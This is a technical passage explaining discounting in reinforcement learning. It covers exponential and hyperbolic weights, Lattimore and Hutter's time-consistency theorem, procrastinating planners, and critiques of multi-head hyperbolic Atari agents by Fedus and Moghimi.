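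The choice can change which policy looks better. At the fork between 6 now and 10 in two steps, an agent trained with γ = 0.7 values the 10 at 4.9 and takes the 6, which is correct under its own discount but a loss of 4 in undiscounted reward. The two measures agree on this fork once γ exceeds about 0.775. A theorem named after David Blackwell guarantees that every finite problem has a threshold below 1 above which the best discounted policy stops changing, but the threshold depends on the problem.

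Training with a lower discount factor γ can still give better undiscounted scores. Zhang and colleagues tried critics with γ from 0.95 to 1 on their robot tasks and scored the agents without discounting. The best setting was always below 1, partly because distant rewards add noise to the critic's targets.

Zhang and colleagues argue that long horizons also require features that are harder to learn. In one test, they replaced discounting with a fixed cut-off, so the critic predicted the sum of the next H rewards. A medium H usually worked best when the network learned only the horizons up to H, but when it always learned all 1,024 horizons, the longest was almost always among the best. In that set-up, choosing a shorter horizon no longer made the features easier to learn, so the longest had the advantage because it matches the undiscounted score.

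*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the gap deliberately, training a language model with a γ below 1 to shorten its reasoning. It searches for the lowest γ that keeps accuracy as high as it is without discounting.

*ProCredit* (2026), which studies language-model agents that work over many turns, shows that an extra turn without reward lowers the return by 1 − γ times the discounted value of what follows. With γ = 0.95, ten such turns before a final reward of 1 lower its value by about 0.40, even if the agent needed them to succeed. ProCredit does not discount the score for a whole attempt, but it does discount the credit for single turns when γ is below 1. Two equally successful attempts can therefore have the same overall score but different credit for their turns.

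### Raising the discount factor during training

Because the bias of the software update shrinks with 1 − γ, an agent could start with a low γ to reduce noise and raise it during training. Nota proves that this works if the step size falls in the standard way, slowly enough that learning never stalls but fast enough that it settles, and 1 − γ shrinks at least as fast as the step size. For example, if the step size is 1/i at update i, setting γ to 1 − 1/i is enough. γ then reaches 0.99 after 100 updates and 0.9999 after 10,000.

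If the return stays bounded, as it does in the finite episodes Nota considers, the gradient of the undiscounted return goes to zero. This is the usual guarantee for gradient ascent, which can still end at a mediocre policy that no small change can improve. Nota's conclusion mentions convergence to "the optimal policy", which is more than the theorem proves. The proof also assumes exact updates and a limit on how sharply the policy can respond to changes in its parameters. Nota concedes that standard neural networks rarely satisfy this limit.

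### Whether preferences change over time

Dropping the outer factor γᵗ from the training rule leaves the update with no single objective, but it does not make the agent's goals shift during an episode. With exponential discounting, the best action at a later state is the same whether judged from the start of the episode or from that state, as in Strotz's harmony case.

In the long yes-or-no example, the policy conflicts with the critic's values at a single moment, and no preference reverses. With γ = 0.99, the best plan from the start is to answer no and then yes, and yes is still best when the agent reaches the second decision. The agent's mistake is to answer yes at the first decision, where an exact critic values yes at 1 less than no.

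The bad choice comes from how the training rule trades off states against each other when they share a parameter. It would remain if every value were exact, a test result that in the earlier cases would have pointed to dynamic inconsistency. Here, though, restoring the outer factor removes the bad choice without changing any reward, value or discount rate.

The shared parameter creates a real conflict between what the agent prefers at the start and what it prefers at the second decision. If the agent could set the parameter only once, at the start, it would choose no for both decisions, since 0 is better than −0.51. If it could set the parameter again at the second decision, it would choose yes, because the −1 would already be in the past. The same conflict can arise without discounting (γ = 1). If the rewards for yes were −3 and then 2, with no later penalty, the agent would still prefer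 no for both at the start and yes at the second decision. The conflict arises because one parameter sets both decisions. Separate parameters would remove it, but they would not help an agent with hyperbolic discounting.

Changing γ during training comes closer to dynamic inconsistency. Five steps before the fork, an agent with γ = 0.7 values the 6 at 1.01 and the 10 at 0.82, so it plans to take the 6. If γ has risen to 0.9 by the time it reaches the fork, it values the 10 at 8.1 and waits for it. The agent has learned nothing new about the rewards, and its estimates can be exact at both moments. This meets the definition of dynamic inconsistency, although a hyperbolic agent would become less patient rather than more. In practice, a schedule changes γ little within an episode, and the changes stop when training ends.

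## A planner that puts off its reward forever

When γ rises during training, the agent weights delayed rewards differently as it gets older. Lattimore and Hutter proposed a framework in 2011 that covers every such change. At each age, the agent has a list of discount weights, one for each future time step, and it chooses the plan with the highest weighted sum of rewards. The list at age 2 need not resemble the list at age 1. One reason Lattimore and Hutter give for allowing this, in *General Time Consistent Discounting* (2013), is that people plan further ahead as they grow up. Children plan months or at most years ahead, while adults also think about retirement.

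The framework assumes that the agent can calculate the best plan for its environment without error. The agent has no learned values that could be wrong, so if it changes its plan without new information, the cause must be the weights.

### Which lists of weights agree with each other

Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent's choices are time consistent in every environment exactly when each later list is a rescaling of the first. That is, for each age n there must be a positive number αₙ such that, for every date t from n onwards,

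weight of date t at age n = αₙ × weight of date t at age 1

One direction of the proof is short. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies the value of every plan by that number, so the ranking of plans stays the same.

For the other direction, suppose that a later list is not a rescaling of the first. Then the relative weight of some pair of dates differs between the lists. Suppose the agent chooses between a reward of r at the earlier date and a reward of 1 at the later one, with r between the two relative weights. The agent prefers the earlier reward under one list and the later reward under the other. The hyperbolic agent's choice between 6 and 10 is the case r = 0.6, which lies between the relative weights of 3/4 at the start and 1/3 at step five.

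Strotz's result follows if the weights depend only on delay. Call the weights for delays of 0, 1 and 2 steps w₀, w₁ and w₂. Rewards one and two steps away have weights w₁ and w₂ now, and w₀ and w₁ after one step. The second pair is a rescaling of the first only if w₁/w₀ = w₂/w₁. The same holds for every later pair, so each step of delay must multiply the weight by the same number, which is exponential discounting. (An agent with γ = 0 fails the condition on a technicality, because it starts out indifferent to all its later choices.)

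Rules that depend on the date itself allow more variety:

| Rule | Weight at age n of a reward at date t | Time consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | γ^(t − n) | Yes |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + k(t − n)) | No |
| Constant horizon | 1 if t − n is below H, otherwise 0 | No |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 if t is below m, otherwise 0 | Yes |
| Power | 1/t^β, with β above 1 | Yes |

Power discounting makes an agent more patient as it ages. With β = 1.01, a reward six steps away has 0.14 times the weight of an immediate one at age 1, and 0.94 times at age 100. The agent is still consistent, because the relative weight of rewards at any two fixed dates never changes. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) points out that every fixed effective horizon is too short for some task, which is why a growing horizon is useful.

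Raising γ from one step to the next, by contrast, changes how much weight the agent gives one fixed date relative to another, so the agent is inconsistent over time even though it discounts exponentially at each step. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) studies agents that have a different γ at each step and apply it to the whole future.

### Always planning to collect at the next step

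Lattimore and Hutter show how bad the results can be using an agent with a constant horizon of two steps, which counts the immediate reward and the next one in full and ignores everything later. At each step, the agent can either wait or collect a reward, after which it gets nothing more. The available reward rises from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on.

At the first step, the agent compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and waits, intending to collect 2/3. At the second step, 3/4 comes within its horizon, so it waits again. The same thing happens at every step, so the agent earns zero forever.

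An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 assigns values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 and 0.583 to collecting at steps one to four. It plans to collect at the third step and does so, because 0.75 now is worth more than 0.8 a step later, which is discounted to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. An agent with a fixed lifetime also collects, because its deadline does not move forward with every step as the two-step agent's does. If it counts every reward up to step ten and none afterwards, it waits until step ten and gets 10/11.

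An agent can delay forever without abandoning a plan. In a 2006 paper, Hutter uses almost the same rewards to show that agents with no deadline and no discounting are "lazy". Such an agent can always get a larger reward by collecting later, so it has no best plan. The two-step agent, by contrast, has a best plan at every step but abandons it one step later.

Many game-playing programs search a fixed number of moves ahead and search again after each move, so their horizon shifts in the same way. Lattimore and Hutter note that serious inconsistency seems rare in these programs, presumably because few games reward waiting like this.

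In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) studied robot controllers that plan with a learned model of how the world responds to actions. The usual training objective scores a plan by how close to the goal it ends. But the controller carries out only the first part of the plan before it makes a new one, and the new plan has a new end. They found that such a controller often kept approaching the goal while postponing its arrival, which they call horizon-reset procrastination.

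In Lattimore and Hutter's terms, this objective gives a weight of 1 to the last step of the plan and 0 to all the others, and these weights shift forward each time the controller replans. A plan that arrives early and stays put scores as well as one that arrives at the last step, so the objective neither rewards nor penalises delay. This may be why the controller procrastinated in many cases but not all.

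The proposed remedy takes its timing from recorded journeys. If the goal in a training example was reached three steps into the recording, the new objective scores the plan's distance from the goal at step three and penalizes moving away afterwards. The controller never receives the step number as an input, so it needs no deadline when it is in use.

On PushT, an object-pushing task, the resulting controller succeeded in 94% of trials when it replanned after every block of actions and in 88% when it replanned after every five blocks. (The paper's introduction gives 98% for the first setting.) A standard search planner succeeded in only 34% of trials when it replanned after every block, but in 90% when it replanned after every five. Repeated postponement would produce this pattern if the search also scored only the end of the plan. However, the two planners differ in much more than their objectives,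 so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new objective.

### The cost of being nearly consistent

A lookahead limit makes even an exponential agent slightly inconsistent, because each step brings one more date into view. Rounding errors in the weights can do the same. Lattimore and Hutter's continuity theorem limits the harm. It compares the plan that is best by the agent's first list with what the agent actually does when it replans at every step, and it measures the loss by the first list. If rewards lie between 0 and 1,

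loss ≤ ε + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + ... + Δ_(T−1)

Here Δₙ is the difference between the lists at ages n and n + 1, summed over the dates still ahead. T is the date from which the remaining rewards are worth at most ε by the first list, whatever the agent does.

The proof replaces the original plan one step at a time. Suppose the agent follows its first plan for one step and then switches to the plan that is best by its second list. The switch does not lower the plan's value under the second list, so it can lower the value under the first list by at most Δ₁, the amount by which the two lists differ. Later switches add Δ₂, Δ₃ and so on to this bound.

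The lists need a common scale to be compared, because an exponential agent that restarts its weights at 1 on every step produces lists that look different but rank all plans identically. With γ = 0.9 and a common scale, an agent limited to ten steps of lookahead can lose at most 2.27, when the highest possible value by the first list is 6.51. With a limit of 50 steps, the maximum loss is 0.05 out of 9.95. A long enough lookahead therefore makes the inconsistency negligible.

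For the two-step agent, each Δ is 1 and T is 3, so the theorem limits the loss to at most 2. Two rewards can never be worth more than 2 by the agent's first list, so this limit rules out no possible loss. The agent actually loses 2/3, the reward it first planned to collect.

The limit cannot be much tighter in general. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that ignores the immediate reward and counts every later reward in full up to a final date. At any step it can leave a corridor for a steady income that is very slightly higher the further it has gone, so it always prefers to leave one step later. With a final date of ten, it loses almost 8, measured by its first list, and the theorem's limit is barely above 8.

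### Procrastination in a simulator

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues tested these ideas in AIXIjs, a browser-based simulator (*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, 2017). Their agent has a perfect model of its environment, so it has nothing to learn.

The agent has two actions. One gives a reward of 4 immediately and returns the agent to the start. The other gives nothing until the agent has taken it six times in a row, and then gives 1,000. Over 200 steps, an agent that always takes the 4 earns 792, and one that always works towards the 1,000 earns 33,000.

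The agent plans by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the branches that have produced the most reward so far. For exponential and hyperbolic discounting, it looked ten steps ahead and used 10,000 samples. Lamont and colleagues extracted a plan by following the highest-valued action at each level of the tree. They counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from the one in the plan made a step earlier. They ignored older plans because the search is unreliable near its depth limit, so the test could miss an agent that departs only from those older plans.

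With exponential discounting, the agent never broke a plan at any γ from 0.1 to 1.0. It always took the 4 when γ was 0.4 or lower and always worked towards the 1,000 when γ was 0.6 or higher. At γ = 0.5, it switched erratically between the two.

Lamont and colleagues varied the steepness of hyperbolic discounting, κ, from 1.0 to 3.0 in increments of 0.2. They found inconsistent actions only at κ = 1.8, where the agent broke its plan at all 200 steps. At each step it planned to take the 4 once more and then spend six steps earning the 1,000, but at the next step it made the same plan again. It finished with 792.

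With power discounting and β = 1.01, the agent took the reward of 4 for about 100 steps. It then occasionally collected the reward of 1,000, and eventually collected only that. It earned 15,412 and never departed from its plans. This run used a seven-step lookahead and 100,000 samples. Lamont and colleagues attribute the change to the agent's growing horizon.

### The printed settings do not produce this behaviour

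The full paper reports that the agent was short-sighted when κ was below 1.8 and far-sighted when it was above. This contradicts the formula, in which a larger κ reduces the weight of distant rewards. The paper also lists two different plans for κ = 1.8. In a shorter conference version, Lamont and colleagues report that the agent was far-sighted below 1.8 and short-sighted above it, which agrees with the formula.

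Neither version explains why the agent would procrastinate at κ = 1.8. If it starts at once, the 1,000 arrives five steps after the first action and is worth 1,000/(1 + 1.8 × 5) = 100. If it takes the 4 first, the total is 4 + 1,000/(1 + 1.8 × 6), or about 89, so the agent should start immediately. Waiting one step is better only when κ is much larger. At κ = 9, for example, starting at once is worth 21.7 and waiting one step is worth 22.2.

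The other results have a similar problem. The table shows what the printed formulas give for the first 1,000 if the agent starts at once, and for taking the 4 throughout the lookahead:

| Setting | Start at once | Always take the 4 | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.4 | 10.2 | 6.7 | Always takes the 4 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.5 | 31.3 | 8.0 | Switches erratically |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1.8 | 100 | 8.9 | Always plans to start at the next step |
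| Power, β = 1.01, first step | 164 | 10.3 | Takes the 4 for about 100 steps |

Lamont and colleagues suggest that the agent was erratic at γ = 0.5 because the two policies had similar values, but by this calculation one is worth almost four times the other. In every row, the agent was more short-sighted than an exact planner would be. The search may have failed to find the sequence of six unrewarded steps, or the code may have discounted more steeply than the printed formulas.

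Imperfect search could even explain the change under power discounting. All the weights shrink as the agent ages, but the search rule's exploration term does not. Later searches would therefore explore more, and might find the reward of 1,000 for that reason alone.

The program recorded a plan and broke it 200 times in a row. But the experiment cannot establish that hyperbolic discounting was the cause, because a poor search can produce inaccurate values even with perfect knowledge of the environment.

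### A task that the agent never starts

A smaller example gives the same behaviour without any search error. An agent receives 6 at every step until it starts a task. The task pays 100 three steps after the agent starts it, and nothing else follows. The agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 and looks ten steps ahead, counting the current one. These are the values of its plans:

| Plan | Calculation | Value |
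|---|---|---|
| Start now | 100/4 | 25.0 |
| Wait one step, then start | 6 + 100/5 | 26.0 |
| Wait two steps, then start | 6 + 6/2 + 100/6 | 25.7 |
| Wait three steps, then start | 6 + 6/2 + 6/3 + 100/7 | 25.3 |
| Never start | 6 × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/10) | 17.6 |

Waiting one step is best, so the agent takes the 6 and plans to start at the next step. There it faces the same choices with the same values, so it takes the 6 again and never starts. The rewards it receives over those ten steps are worth 17.6 by its first valuation, less than any plan that would have started in time to receive the reward it keeps putting off.

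This is a loss only under that valuation. Someone who added up the rewards over 30 steps would prefer the 180 the agent collects to the 106 it planned to get. The two-step agent fails more clearly, since it earns nothing by any measure.

The hyperbolic weights make the agent break its plan, and the moving lookahead lets it do so forever. If the lookahead ended at a fixed date, ten steps after the beginning, the agent would put off the task until the last step at which it could start and still get the task's reward. It would take the 6 six times before starting. At the beginning, the agent would value this course at 24.7, compared with 26 for its plan. Removing the limit would not help, because an endless series of 6s has an infinite sum under hyperbolic weights.

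An agent that discounts exponentially may also never start, but it will not keep planning to start. Suppose the lookahead is unlimited and starting now is worth S. If waiting one step is better, then 6 + γS is greater than S, so S is less than 6/(1 − γ), the value of taking the 6 forever. An agent that prefers a one-step delay therefore prefers an endless one even more. With γ = 0.4, starting now is worth 6.4 and never starting is worth 10, so the agent plans never to start and keeps to that plan. With γ = 0.9, starting now is worth 72.9 and waiting one step is worth 71.6, so the agent starts immediately.

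The exponential agent with γ = 0.4 and the hyperbolic agent behave identically, since both take the reward of 6 at every step. They differ only in their plans, but an observer can read a planner's plan directly and compare it with the action the planner takes next.

The hyperbolic agent is dynamically inconsistent even though its estimates of every reward, date and plan value are exact. Its only error is to predict that it will keep to its plan. It departs from the plan because it discounts each reward by its delay from the present, so the relative weights of the rewards change as time passes. This kind of procrastination is the clearest case of dynamic inconsistency because learning more about the environment would not remove it.

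Keeping the first list of weights would remove the inconsistency, as in the choice between 6 and 10. With those weights, starting at step one is worth 100/5 = 20 and waiting another step is worth 3 + 100/6, or about 19.7, so the agent would start as planned. According to Moghimi and colleagues, the first attempt to use hyperbolic discounting in deep reinforcement learning did not account for the need for policies that depend on elapsed time.

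## An Atari agent that learns with many discount factors at once

Ordinary bootstrapping with one discount factor cannot learn hyperbolic values. In 2019, Fedus and colleagues worked around this with an agent that learns ten value functions at once, each with its own discount factor γ. The agent learns each function by ordinary bootstrapping and can choose actions using a weighted sum of them. Only the sum is meant to be hyperbolic.

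### A hyperbola made of exponentials

Take a reward t steps away and average its exponential weight, γᵗ, over every γ between 0 and 1. An immediate reward gets a weight of 1. A reward one step away gets the average of γ, which is 1/2, and a reward two steps away gets the average of γ², which is 1/3. In general,

∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1/(1 + t)

This is the hyperbolic weight with k = 1. For any other k, the average of γ^(kt) is 1/(1 + kt), so each value function uses γ^k as its discount factor. With k = 0.01, for example, a γ of 0.5 becomes a discount factor of 0.993.

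A return is a weighted sum of rewards, so what holds for the weights also holds for the values. If a policy π has an exponential value for every γ, and these values are finite, its hyperbolic value is their average:

Q(hyperbolic, π) = ∫₀¹ Q(discount factor γ^k, π) dγ

A program cannot learn infinitely many value functions, so Fedus and colleagues replace the integral with a finite sum. They divide the range of γ into intervals, learn one value function for the lower end of each, and weight each function by its interval's width. In the Atari agent, these value functions are ten output heads on one neural network. Each head is a single layer on top of shared features, so adding heads takes little extra computation.

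Ten heads can be enough for a small problem. Moghimi and colleagues tried the same approximation on a grid with six possible targets and three hyperbolic agents that differed in their attitude to risk. Three heads gave the right target for one of the agents, six heads for two, and ten heads for all three.

### Which next action each head assumes

The identity holds only if every value in the average is for the same fixed policy, and Fedus and colleagues write their equations that way. But they give no algorithm listing and do not state which next action each head's training target uses, referring only to "standard Q-learning". Taken literally, that means each head takes the maximum of its own values in the next state, and so learns the value of the best policy for its own γ.

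The fork between 6 now and 10 in two steps shows why this matters. Suppose an agent has two heads, with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and weights them equally:

| At the fork | Head with γ = 0.5 | Head with γ = 0.9 | Equal blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Wait for the 10 | 2.5 | 8.1 | 5.3 |
| Each head's own maximum | 6 | 8.1 | 7.05 |

If each head takes its own maximum over actions, the blended value of the fork is 7.05. This combines one head's value for taking the 6 with the other's value for waiting. The agent can do only one of these, so no policy has a value of 7.05.

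The excess carries back to earlier states. Five steps before the fork, the blend would be 2.49, but waiting for the 10 is worth only 2.43 from there, and taking the 6 is worth 1.87. An agent offered 2.45 to leave at that point would refuse and continue, even though neither option is worth that much. Delusional bias has a similar effect, but it arises because the network cannot express some policies. A larger network would not help here, because the excess can occur even when each head's values are exactly right for its own policy.

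Training every head on the same next action fixes the problem. All the heads then evaluate one policy, and their blend is that policy's value under the blended discount. Moghimi and colleagues' published algorithm picks one next action from the blended values and uses it in every head's target.

### Weights as beliefs about risk

The weights on the heads can also be interpreted in terms of risk. In Sozou's argument, γᵗ is the probability of surviving t steps under a known, constant risk. Fedus and colleagues express that risk as a hazard rate λ, where γ = e^(−λ).

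The agent's belief about λ gives hyperbolic weights when it is an exponential distribution with mean k. With k = 1, every per-step survival probability γ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the average of γᵗ over all γ is the agent's chance of surviving t steps.

Different beliefs about λ produce different discount curves. For example, if λ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and k, the discount weight is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt). The agent can approximate this curve by changing the weights on its heads.

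Fedus and colleagues prove that, for every policy, the hyperbolic value in a safe environment equals the expected undiscounted reward in an environment that draws a hazard rate at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. An agent trained with hyperbolic discounting in a safe environment should therefore be prepared for a later environment with an unknown but constant hazard rate. They note that real risks may also change over time or depend on the agent's actions, which their model leaves out.

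### Pathworld: one choice under an unknown risk

Pathworld tests this idea. The agent chooses one of several paths and follows it to the end. The first path has 1 step and a reward of 1, the second has 4 steps and a reward of 2, the third has 9 steps and a reward of 3, and so on. There is no hazard during training, but each evaluation episode has its own hidden hazard rate, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05.

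The true value of path i is therefore i/(1 + 0.05i²). The fourth and fifth paths tie for the best, at 2.22. An agent with γ = 0.975 also ranks the fourth path highest, but values it at 2.67. It would value a 100-step path with a reward of 10, whose true value is 1.67, at only 0.80. No single γ gives a discount that falls steeply enough at first and slowly enough later to match the true values.

Averaged over the paths, the hyperbolic agent's values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single γ. This advantage depends on the agent's belief about the risk being right:

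| True hazard rates | Agent's discounting | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 0.05 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Exponential, mean 0.05 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | 0.493 |
| Exponential, mean 0.05 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.025 | 0.814 |
| Exponential, mean 0.05 | Best single γ | 0.566 |
| Uniform, same mean | Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | 0.235 |
| Uniform, same mean | γ = 0.975 | 0.266 |

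Fedus and colleagues conclude that hyperbolic discounting is preferable even when the agent's belief about risk is somewhat wrong. It did outperform most of the single discount factors they tried, but a hyperbolic agent that assumed half the true mean risk did worse than the best single factor. When the hazard rates came from a uniform distribution, hyperbolic discounting was only slightly better.

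Pathworld cannot reveal a preference reversal, because the agent chooses a path at the start and has no later chance to switch. There is also no question of which next action each head's value estimate should assume, since the agent can only follow the chosen path to its end.

### Atari and the ablation

Fedus and colleagues built their Atari agent on Rainbow, a Q-learning agent that adds six improvements to DQN, but kept only three of the six. They gave it ten heads and used the hyperbolic blend to choose its actions. This agent, Hyper-Rainbow, did better than Rainbow in 14 of 19 randomly chosen games, with three seeds per game.

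Unlike Rainbow, Hyper-Rainbow acts on hyperbolic values and trains its shared features to predict returns over many horizons. To separate the effects of these two changes, Fedus and colleagues built Multi-Rainbow, which also learns with ten heads but acts only on the one with the largest γ. Multi-Rainbow did nearly as well as Hyper-Rainbow, and the difference was not significant. They concluded that the improvement came from learning over many horizons, which serves as an auxiliary task that produces better features.

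Across 60 games, Multi-Rainbow's final score was higher than Rainbow's in 39, lower in 18 and equal in 3. A few differences were very large. In Seaquest, Multi-Rainbow scored about 65,000 and Rainbow about 11,800, while in Private Eye, Multi-Rainbow scored about 900 and Rainbow about 21,600. The benefit depended on the rest of the agent. Adding many horizons to C51, a simpler agent, helped in 9 of 10 games, but in 4 of those 10 the multi-horizon agent did worse with prioritised replay, which reuses surprising experiences more often.

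The ablation is good evidence for the auxiliary task but weak evidence about hyperbolic discounting. To keep learning stable, Fedus and colleagues capped the discount factors at 0.99, and their listed settings use k = 0.01. By the spacing in the released code, as Moghimi and colleagues describe it, one head then has a γ of 0 and the other nine lie between about 0.969 and 0.989. Their blend has almost none of the long tail of a hyperbola:

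| Delay of the reward | Hyperbolic, k = 0.01 | Blend of the ten heads | Largest head alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 500 steps | 0.17 | about 0.001 | 0.004 |

(The weights in the blend are scaled so that an immediate reward counts as 1.)

With these settings, the supposedly hyperbolic agent is more short-sighted than the exponential agent it was compared with. Lowering the cap from 0.999 to 0.99 also raised the error in Pathworld from 0.002 to 0.233. The Atari result therefore cannot show whether a properly hyperbolic agent would have played differently.

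### Two heads at the fork

Even with exact values and a good approximation, fixed weights on the heads produce a preference reversal. The agent with heads of 0.5 and 0.9 compares a reward of 6 after five steps with a reward of 10 after seven:

| | 6, γ = 0.5 | 6, γ = 0.9 | 6, blend | 10, γ = 0.5 | 10, γ = 0.9 | 10, blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.19 | 3.54 | 1.87 | 0.08 | 4.78 | 2.43 |
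| After four steps | 3.00 | 5.40 | 4.20 | 1.25 | 7.29 | 4.27 |
| After five steps | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 2.50 | 8.10 | 5.30 |

At the start, the blend values the 10 at 2.43 and the 6 at 1.87. It still ranks the 10 slightly higher after four steps, but at step five it ranks the 6 higher. This switch happens even though the γ = 0.5 head always ranks the 6 higher and the γ = 0.9 head always ranks the 10 higher.

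The balance between the two heads shifts because the short-sighted head assigns hardly any value to either reward from a distance. At the start, its estimate for the 6 is only 0.11 higher than for the 10, while the far-sighted head's estimate for the 10 is higher by 1.24. By step five, these gaps are 3.5 and 2.1. The agent's ranking changes even though both heads are exact, so this is a case of dynamic inconsistency.

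The reversal disappears if the agent multiplies each head's weight by its γ raised to the power of the elapsed time and rescales the weights to add up to 1. After five steps, the factors are 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031 and 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590, so the weights change from 50% each to 5% and 95%. Waiting for the 10 is now worth 0.05 × 2.5 + 0.95 × 8.1, or about 7.8, so the agent waits instead of taking the 6.

With these new weights, every value at step five is the corresponding value at the start divided by 0.31, so the ranking cannot change. This is the rescaling condition in Lattimore and Hutter's theorem.

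### The new weights are what survival teaches

Bayes' rule gives the same correction if the weights are beliefs about risk. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that its chance of surviving each step is 50% or 90%. Its chance of lasting five steps is 3.1% in the first case and 59% in the second. After lasting five steps, the agent should multiply each belief by the matching chance and rescale the results to sum to 1. This gives 5% and 95%, the same as the corrected weights.

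The agent's chance of lasting two more steps is then 0.05 × 0.25 + 0.95 × 0.81, or about 78%, so the reward of 10 is worth 7.8. The fixed-weight agent instead uses the starting chance of 53% at every step, as if the episode had just begun.

If the environment drew a new risk at every step, past survival would give the agent no reason to change its weights, but its preference still should not switch. The chance of surviving each step would be 70% on average, so the chance of surviving t steps would be 0.7ᵗ, which is exponential discounting. The agent would prefer the 6 both at the start, by 1.01 to 0.82, and at the fork, by 6 to 4.9. With a lasting risk, it would prefer the 10 throughout, so it has no reason to switch in that case either.

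*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) applies the same updating in continuous time. It weights a future reward by the probability that the agent survives until then, given that it has survived until now. For hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the expected hazard rate falls from 1 at the start to 1/6 after five units of time. Both the value function and the best policy therefore depend on elapsed time as well as the state.

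Their method requires a known model of the environment, which the Atari agent does not have. They also prove that the plain hyperbola gives infinite values if a task never ends and its rewards stay above some positive level. If rewards are bounded, values stay finite under the faster-falling curve 1/(1 + kt)^p, where p is greater than one.

### Two meanings of reversal

Schultheis and colleagues criticise the 2019 agent because its value function and policy are static, so it fails to model preference reversals over time. Moghimi and colleagues repeat the criticism. This can be confusing, because the two-head agent with fixed weights just reversed its preference, and their correction removes that reversal.

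They describe a different pattern. Suppose a hyperbolic agent with k = 1 always measures delays from the start of the episode. If it reaches the fork at step zero, the 10 is worth the same as 3.33 received right away, so the agent takes the 6. If it reaches the same fork at step five, the 10 is worth the same as 7.5 received at that step, so it waits. The agent behaves differently in the same state at different times, which a static policy cannot do. But its ranking of any two dated rewards never changes as they approach, so its preferences do not reverse in the usual sense.

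The static agent, by contrast, always makes the same choice at the fork, but that choice can conflict with what it preferred earlier.

Moghimi and colleagues illustrate the kind of reversal they study with a simulated investor who can pay for one goal halfway through an episode and a more expensive one at the end. When episodes had 30 periods and the late goal was worth twice as much as the early one, an investor with γ = 0.99 bought the early goal in 28% of episodes and the late one in 70%. A hyperbolic investor with k = 0.05 bought the early goal in 44% and the late one in 59%.

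They take this as evidence that exponential discounting cannot capture such preferences. But the investor can receive rewards at only two dates, and the hyperbolic curve gives the later date 0.7 times the weight of the earlier one. An investor who discounts exponentially with γ of about 0.976 would give it the same relative weight and, if risk-neutral, would have the same best policy. The experiment therefore shows greater impatience, not a distinctively hyperbolic pattern.

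### A Bellman equation with a clock

Once the agent measures all delays from the start, it can use a Bellman equation again. The discount factor for each step is the ratio of two neighbouring weights, d(t + 1)/d(t), where d(t) is the weight of a reward at step t:

Q(s, a, t) = the expected value of r + [d(t + 1)/d(t)] × max Q(s′, a′, t + 1)

With k = 1, the discount factor between steps four and five is (1/6)/(1/5) = 5/6. The reward of 6 is worth 5 at step four and 6 at step five, and the reward of 10 is worth 6.25 and then 7.5. Both values rise by the same proportion, which was impossible for the agent that restarted its curve at every step.

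Moghimi and colleagues bring this into the agent with many heads. The network receives the time step as an input, and the agent reweights its heads by γ to the power of elapsed time. Suppose head i has weight wᵢ and discount factor γᵢ. At step t, the agent's score for what happens next is the sum of

wᵢ × γᵢᵗ × (r + γᵢ × the head's value for the next state and action)

The next action affects only the last part, where each head's weight is wᵢ × γᵢᵗ⁺¹. The agent will give the head that same weight when it gets there, so it will choose the action it ranks highest now. With fixed weights, the agent ranks the next action using wᵢ × γᵢ but later chooses it using wᵢ. In the two-head example, at step four it ranks the 10 above the 6 (4.27 to 4.20), but at step five it chooses the 6.

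As time passes, the weight shifts to the head with the largest γ. After 20 steps, the γ = 0.5 head has less than a hundred-thousandth of the total weight, and the agent discounts almost exactly like one with γ = 0.9. This exponential discounting keeps values finite in tasks that never end, but the discount eventually shrinks faster than a hyperbolic one would.

### Does the correction improve play?

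Moghimi and colleagues tested the corrected agent on 50 Atari games with k = 0.05, ten heads and a cap of 0.999. They trained it for 40 million frames, a fifth of the usual amount, with three seeds per game, and left out several games that are especially hard to explore. The corrected agent beat the fixed-weight version in 39 games, with a median gain of 18% and a mean gain of 40%.

The corrected agent knows the time step and the fixed-weight agent does not. They therefore added a control that receives the time step but keeps its weights fixed. They also compared the corrected agent with two exponential agents, one of which learns with ten heads and acts on the largest γ, as Multi-Rainbow does:

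| Corrected agent compared with | Does the other agent know the time? | Games won, out of 50 | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hyperbolic weights | No | 39 | 18.1% |
| Fixed hyperbolic weights, with the time step | Yes | 33 | 8.0% |
| One exponential head, γ = 0.99 | No | 40 | 51.3% |
| Ten heads, acting on the largest γ | No | 36 | 17.0% |

Against the control, the median gain is less than half as large, so access to the time step seems to account for a good part of the original improvement. The time step may be unusually informative here because Moghimi and colleagues turned off the random repetition of actions that Fedus and colleagues had used. In a nearly deterministic game, the time step helps to identify the agent's situation. Neither exponential agent receives it, so comparisons with those agents cannot separate the effect of the discounting from that of the time step.

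The remaining gain over the control may not all come from time consistency either. If the heads are spaced as printed, one head has γ = 0 and a third of the total weight. At every step of the game, the fixed-weight agents therefore value a reward one step away at 0.65 times an immediate one, whereas the hyperbolic curve they are supposed to follow gives 0.95.

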